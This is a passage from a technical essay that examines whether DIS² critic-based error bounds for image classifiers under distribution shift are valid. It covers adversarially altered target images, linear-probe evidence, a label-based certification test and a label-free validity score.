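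Entity13 is the only unaltered shift in the list where the complement loss failed. Source error and the sampling term together came to about 25.5%, so a valid bound required a discrepancy of 21 points. The complement critic reached 18.7 points and the logistic critic reached 23.0, so the class again contained a good enough critic, but this time training with the complement loss did not find it. That loss isn't convex, so training may have ended in a poor local minimum from all 30 starting points.

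The logistic bound on Entity13 was valid, but probably only because of the sampling term. The bound exceeded the true error by 1.9 points, and at δ = 0.01 the sampling term is smaller than that only with roughly 30,000 or more held-out images from each distribution. If the samples were smaller, the logistic critic's measured discrepancy was also below that of the true labels.

Marchant and colleagues caution against comparing results for individual pairs of source and target, because they computed each bound only once and several steps involve randomness. A bound that failed by 2.3 points might hold in a second run. All 17 bounds would have been valid if they had kept whichever critic, logistic or complement, had the larger discrepancy, but even more of the bounds would have been vacuous.

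Mishra and Liu's rerun includes a similar case, their only invalid DIS² bound with logit critics outside domain-adversarial training. It was 1.7 points below the true error. On the same shift, their overlap-aware method, ODD, gave a valid bound 0.3 points above the true error. ODD's critics come from the same class but are rewarded less for disagreeing with ĥ, so its higher bound suggests that the DIS² training run missed a better critic.

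Shifts to new subtypes seem to be difficult for the bound. The three smallest margins between the complement bound and the true error, including the negative one on Entity13, all came from such shifts. Cancelling errors, as in the two-point example, may be the reason. Suppose an animal classifier misclassifies dog breeds absent from its source data as wolves, giving them the same logits as source wolves. If nothing else changes, wolf-like logits become more common in the target, and a critic can gain discrepancy by disagreeing there. If the classifier also misclassifies an equal number of unfamiliar wolves as dogs in the same way, the mix of logits stays the same. The error is then twice as large, but a logit critic gains nothing. Nobody has checked whether errors on these datasets cancel like this, though it would be straightforward because the labels are public.

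### Deliberately altered images

Rosenfeld and Garg justify the assumption partly by saying that nobody chooses the target distribution or the true labels to make ĥ look bad. Marchant and colleagues tested what happens without that premise. They altered a share of the target images so as to make the true error exceed the bound, and then computed the bound as usual. The figures below are averages and counts over the 17 shifts in their published results:

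| Share of images altered | True error | Logistic bound | Logistic bound too low | Complement bound | Complement bound too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 71.1% | 0 of 17 | 80.1% | 1 of 17 |
| 12.5% | 43.3% | 69.5% | 1 of 17 | 79.0% | 1 of 17 |
| 25% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 6 of 17 | 77.9% | 2 of 17 |
| 50% | 58.6% | 68.9% | 10 of 17 | 78.7% | 5 of 17 |

When half the images were altered, the true error rose by 20 points on average, but both bounds fell slightly, so the critics failed to detect the damage. The caution about single runs applies here too, but the overall trend is much too strong to be due to chance in a few runs.

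The logistic bounds that held did so because they were loose to begin with. Before any alteration, the bound that later failed at 12.5% exceeded the true error by the smallest margin of the 17 shifts. The six that failed at 25% had the six smallest margins, and the ten that failed at 50% had the ten smallest. At 50%, every logistic bound below 85% was too low, so the only bounds a user could have relied on were nearly useless.

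The complement loss did better partly because some of its bounds were 100%, and a 100% bound can't fail. With half the images altered, 12 of its 17 bounds were valid, but seven of those were 100%. Five of the other ten failed. On Entity13, for example, the bound was 47.0% but the true error was 69.7%.

Training accounts for some of these failures. On five of the ten shifts where the logistic bound failed at the highest level, training with the complement loss produced a critic in the same class that gave a valid bound. On the other five, all three losses failed, so the logits may have lost the information that any linear critic would need. Sampling is an unlikely cause because the misses were large, averaging 11 points for the logistic loss and 9 for the complement loss.

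A hospital may have little reason to expect deliberately altered slides, but people who send spam or post banned content adapt to the classifier that filters them, so the premise that nobody picks the target data to defeat ĥ is false in those settings. Marchant and colleagues used only logit critics in this experiment, so it is unknown whether critics on the full features, which gave valid bounds after domain-adversarial training, would also do so here.

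## What reason is there to trust the assumption on a new shift, and can it be checked?

The assumption has a good record on benchmarks, but it could still fail at the next hospital, where the shift may be of a different kind. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also argue for it on general grounds. Anyone who later obtains target labels can test it directly.

### Nobody chose the labels to hurt the classifier

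Because the true labeling, unlike the critic, is not chosen to disagree with ĥ on the target, Rosenfeld and Garg expect a sufficiently expressive class to contain a critic at least as unfavorable to ĥ as the true labeling. They add that the true labeling is never the worst case.

This premise is reasonable outside settings such as spam filtering, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. In the worked example, ĥ had a source error of 8% and the critic achieved a discrepancy of 22 points. The worst possible labeling gives 100% target error, a discrepancy of 92 points. Ruling out that labeling still allows a true discrepancy anywhere between 22 and 92 points, which would make the assumption false. The assumption requires the true labeling to be no worse than the best critic in one small class, which is much stronger than requiring that it not be the worst labeling of all.

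Labels chosen with no regard to ĥ can also give it a high error rate. If a coin toss decided the label of every target patch, ĥ would be wrong on about half of them, and the true labeling would have a discrepancy of 42 points, nearly twice the critic's. With ten classes and a ten-sided die, the error would be 90%. Real error rates stay below this because target labels mostly follow patterns that also hold on the source, and the absence of an adversary doesn't guarantee that they will.

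The true labeling also isn't independent of ĥ, because training fits ĥ to the true labels on the source. The true labeling therefore already has one of the two properties that make a critic damaging, which is agreement with ĥ on the source. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, for this reason, its discrepancy may be large under a large shift.

### Simple labelings deserve more belief

Trust in the assumption on a new shift has to rest mainly on an argument from simplicity. The preprint by Rosenfeld and Garg states the principle that if every reasonably simple labeling that roughly fits the source implies a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true labeling. The conference version shortens this to a remark.

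For the tumour classifier, critic training searches the linear labelings that nearly match ĥ on the source, and the most damaging one it finds implies a target error of 30%. If the true error is higher, either the search missed a worse critic or the true labeling lies outside the class. Suppose the search was thorough. A pathologist might give a 20% chance that no linear critic comes close to the true labeling, and think that a quarter of such labelings would be worse for ĥ than the best critic. Both figures are the pathologist's judgment and don't follow from the principle itself. Together they give the assumption a 5% chance of failing, in addition to the 1% that the theorem allows for unlucky samples.

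The search may not be thorough, either: on the frosted photographs, training with the logistic loss missed a much more damaging critic.

There is some general evidence that real labelings are simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real datasets are highly compressible, while almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much. Neural networks are also biased toward functions with short descriptions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that this bias brings no gain on average over all possible target functions, so it is useful only when there is reason to expect a relatively simple target. The compressibility of real datasets is one such reason.

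However, a labeling can have a short description without being a linear function of the features. If the new hospital's stain is easy to recognize, "take the answer of ĥ and reverse it whenever the new stain is present" is a short rule, and it describes world B from the two-worlds argument, where ĥ is wrong on every target patch. Evidence that real labelings have short descriptions therefore does not rule out world B. The linear critic class usually does rule it out, but only because we defined the class that way.

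*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that when machine learning researchers prefer functions with a mathematical property such as smoothness or low norm, they are making a substantive assumption about which models are good, even if they call the property simplicity and the preference Occam's razor. The choice of language in which to measure simplicity is part of that assumption. DIS² uses one network's features as that language, and a labeling that is linear in those features may be far from linear in another network's.

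I would treat the principle as an empirical claim about networks. It is plausible to the extent that linear functions of a trained network's features come close to the true labels after a shift. Researchers have measured how close they come.

### Can a linear layer recover the true labels?

The usual experiment is to freeze a trained network, train a new last layer on some labeled target data, and measure the resulting accuracy. If some linear layer makes few errors on both source and target, the ideal joint error λ is small, and the best critic can fall short of the true labeling by only a small amount.

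Rosenfeld and Garg rely on three earlier studies:

- Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied data in which some classes are far more common than others. Ordinary training gave the most generalizable features, and readjusting only the final classifier was enough for good results on the rare classes.
- Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) put their claim in the title, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, such as waterbirds appearing mostly in front of water. They retrained the last layer on data with equal numbers from each combination of class and background.
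- Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, fine-tuned networks on several domains and tested them on a new one. A linear layer that also saw labeled data from the new domain was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods, which saw none. It usually did about as well as retraining the whole network on the same data, with a gap of about 5 points on a few domains.

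The third study comes closest to measuring λ, because its linear layer had to fit the old and new domains together. As a control, the study tried the same procedure on the network's features from before fine-tuning. It did not work reliably there, so the result was not simply due to having a large number of features.

Later work has found limits. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on every layer of frozen networks, using plenty of labeled target data. If the last hidden layer held everything useful, earlier layers would offer no advantage. The figures are the gain in target accuracy from using the best earlier layer instead, in percentage points:

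| Target data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with changed colours | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Faces, least accurate group | +6.3 | – |

On the coloured digits, a linear classifier could get useful information from an earlier layer of the ResNet that it could not get from the last one. On the waterbird photographs, the layers barely differed. A new last layer trained on target data reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, against 94.0% for the layer before it. The same last layer reached only 79.4% when trained on source data, so the features were adequate but training on the source labels did not produce the right linear function.

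Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why retraining the last layer works. It helped mainly when the new data had a better balance of groups than the original training data, and did not help when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their first explanation, a geometric property of the features. Retraining can only work if the original training learned the features that define the class, and not just the misleading ones. For example, it would not help a tumour network that had learned stain but nothing about cell shape.

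Several 2026 studies suggest when features are likely to be missing. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, about 90,000 of them on 15 vision models. Probes at the best location in the network outperformed probes on the final output by a wider margin on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87), and the margin also grew as CIFAR-10 test images were corrupted more severely. On RxRx1, a cell microscopy dataset with over a thousand classes, linear probes on the final output of four large models were right at most 5.1% of the time, and probing the best location only roughly doubled that.

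Network size also matters. *AdapterTune* (2026) adds small trainable modules to frozen vision transformers. Retraining the whole network did better than this in only four of 15 main settings, and all four combined a small network with a large shift. According to the paper, such cases require rewriting the features, not just recombining them, which is all a linear critic can do.

Even a strong modern network can leave part of the accuracy gap under a shift if it is kept frozen. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested recognition of objects without their usual surroundings. With the network frozen, better training images cut the accuracy gap between typical and atypical scenes from 23.9 to 6.0 points, while fine-tuning the whole network on similar images removed it. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the step that averages features over image positions just before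 the last layer. Replacing the average with a learned weighting improved robustness on every dataset tested.

A linear layer on the features often comes close to the true labels, but less reliably when the shift is large or the network is small, which is also when a user most needs the bound to be correct. Even coming close is only a weak guarantee. If a linear layer is right on 95% of the source and 88% of the target, then λ is at most 17 points, so the best critic could still fall short by nearly as much as the 22 points in the worked example.

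On the other hand, a critic only needs to disagree with the classifier sufficiently more on the shifted data than on the source data, which it can do without predicting the true labels accurately. Uselis and Oh found that the last hidden layer is more sensitive to a shift than earlier layers are, and moves images from underrepresented groups further from the training images. This makes the true labels harder to recover but makes it easier for a critic to disagree with the classifier on those images. It may help explain why feature critics never gave an invalid bound in the original tests.

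All of these experiments used critics on the full features or earlier layers, so none of this evidence carries over to critics on the logits, which Rosenfeld and Garg recommend. A new linear layer on the tumour classifier's two logits can move its decision boundary, but it can't use information that ĥ doesn't use. The case for logit critics therefore rests mainly on their record in tests.

### Checking the assumption once labels arrive

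With target labels we can compare the true labeling and the critic directly. If the found-critic version is false, the true target error exceeds the source error plus the critic's discrepancy. Samples blur this comparison, so Rosenfeld and Garg allow a margin. They prove that if

ε_T̂(ĥ) ≤ ε_Ŝ(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) − √( 2(n_S + n_T) · log(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T) )

then either the assumption holds or the samples were unlucky in a way that has a probability of at most δ. The proof is the earlier Hoeffding argument in reverse. The margin is larger than the sampling term of the bound because each target point now contributes both an observed error and a disagreement, so its value can range over 2/n_T instead of 1/n_T.

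In the worked example, the source error plus the discrepancy is 30%. With 5,000 labeled points from each distribution and δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin is 10.5 points. An observed target error of 19.5% or less would certify the assumption. An observed target error of 25% would not certify it, although the assumption would probably be true.

Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test with δ = 10⁻⁶ to networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, leaving out shifts with fewer than 500 target samples. The test certified the assumption in 55.7% of cases for feature critics and 25.7% for logit critics, which is consistent with 39 and 18 cases out of 70. If each critic was fixed before the test, the chance of any false certificate among the 70 cases is below one in ten thousand.

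Keeping the critic with the highest held-out discrepancy is harmless for the error bound, because it can only raise the bound. But it can also overestimate the discrepancy, which makes the certification test easier to pass. With 30 candidate critics, the chance of a false certificate can be up to 30δ, which is 3 in 100,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶ but 30% at δ = 0.01. Using δ/30 in the formula, or a fresh sample for the test, corrects for this.

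The test also certifies loose bounds more easily than tight ones, which are more useful. Feature critics passed more than twice as often as logit critics because their bounds are further above the true error. Without the sampling term, the logit bounds were only about 5 points too high on average, and the test requires a larger margin than that even with 5,000 samples from each distribution.

Failing the test therefore does not refute the assumption, as Rosenfeld and Garg stress. They write that the only rigorous way to refute it would be finding that bounds fail on more than a fraction δ of shifts. But the same argument with the signs reversed can refute it on a single shift. In the worked example, an observed error above 40.5% would refute the assumption at δ = 10⁻⁶, and an error between 19.5% and 40.5% would be inconclusive. More labels shrink this range.

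A hospital with that many labels no longer needs the assumption, however. The table compares the margin for certification with the margin for simply estimating the target error from the labels, both in percentage points:

| Source labels | Target labels | Certification, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Certification, δ = 0.01 | Direct upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 24.7 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
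| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

With 99% confidence, the true error is at most about 7 percentage points above the error observed on 500 randomly chosen, labelled target examples, and this requires no assumption about critics. Certification is useful for research on when the assumption holds. A company that supplies the tumour classifier could also run the test at hospitals that have labels, to judge how much to trust the bound at those that don't. Each certificate covers only one classifier, one critic and one shift, so applying the result to another hospital still requires judging that it is similar.

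### A score that needs no labels

Rosenfeld and Garg also looked for a warning sign that is available before any target labels. They built a *validity score* on the unsteady training of critics with too few principal components. Let a_i be the share of source images on which the critic agrees with ĥ after the i-th pass over the data, and let m be the pass with the highest agreement. The score is

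a_m / ( a₁ + |a₂ − a₁| + |a₃ − a₂| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)| )

If agreement rises to its maximum without falling, the denominator equals a_m and the score is 1. For example, agreement of 90%, 95% and 97% over three passes gives a score of 1. Agreement of 60%, 75%, 65%, 80%, 70% and 90% over six passes gives 0.90/1.30, or 0.69. The score measures only how steadily agreement rises, so a slow, steady climb also gets a 1.

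Across critics with different numbers of components, the score was roughly linearly related to the gap between the bound and the true error. High scores went with loose, valid bounds, and low scores with tight or invalid ones. Users can exploit this by computing bounds with fewer and fewer components and keeping only those whose score is above a threshold:

| Bounds used | Mean absolute error | Coverage |
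|---|---|---|
| Logit critics, no score | 15 points | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 14 points | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 13 points | 88% |
| Score above 0.8 | 10 points | 73% |

The gain is modest. At 88% coverage the error is 13 points. The competing estimator COT, with a learned safety margin, had an error of 11.5 points at almost the same coverage, though it needed labels from other shifts to learn the margin. The correlation may also be of little use for judging any particular hospital. It pools critics with very different numbers of components, and removing components lowers both the score and the bound. That could produce the correlation even if the score could not separate valid from invalid bounds among critics with the same number of components. Rosenfeld and Garg describe the score as the first measure they tried and expect that others could improve on it.

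No improvement can make such a score conclusive. As in the two-worlds argument, the critic's training is the same whether the target labels agree with ĥ or contradict it, so the score is also the same.

A score can still be informative if it has tracked validity on many earlier shifts and the new shift resembles them. But Rosenfeld and Garg criticize confidence-based estimators for this kind of reliance on past performance. A low score is a good reason to try a richer critic class. Even when the score is high, the true labeling may still be worse for ĥ than anything in the class.
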